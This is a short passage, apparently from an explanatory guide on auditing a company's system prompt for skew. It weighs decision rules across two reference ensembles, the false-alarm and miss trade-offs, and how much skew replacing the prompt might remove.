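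The company in the example fails against ensemble A and passes against ensemble B, so the verdict depends on the rule the auditor announced in step 1. If a fail against either ensemble is enough, she has two chances to raise a false alarm instead of one. If she requires both, she will miss more slanted prompts. Either way, she should report both results and then read the two sets of drafts to find out why they differ. She might also add a third set written by people. She can already tell the company that replacing its prompt with an average one would likely remove half of the skew if ensemble A is the better guide, but only a sixth if ensemble B is.
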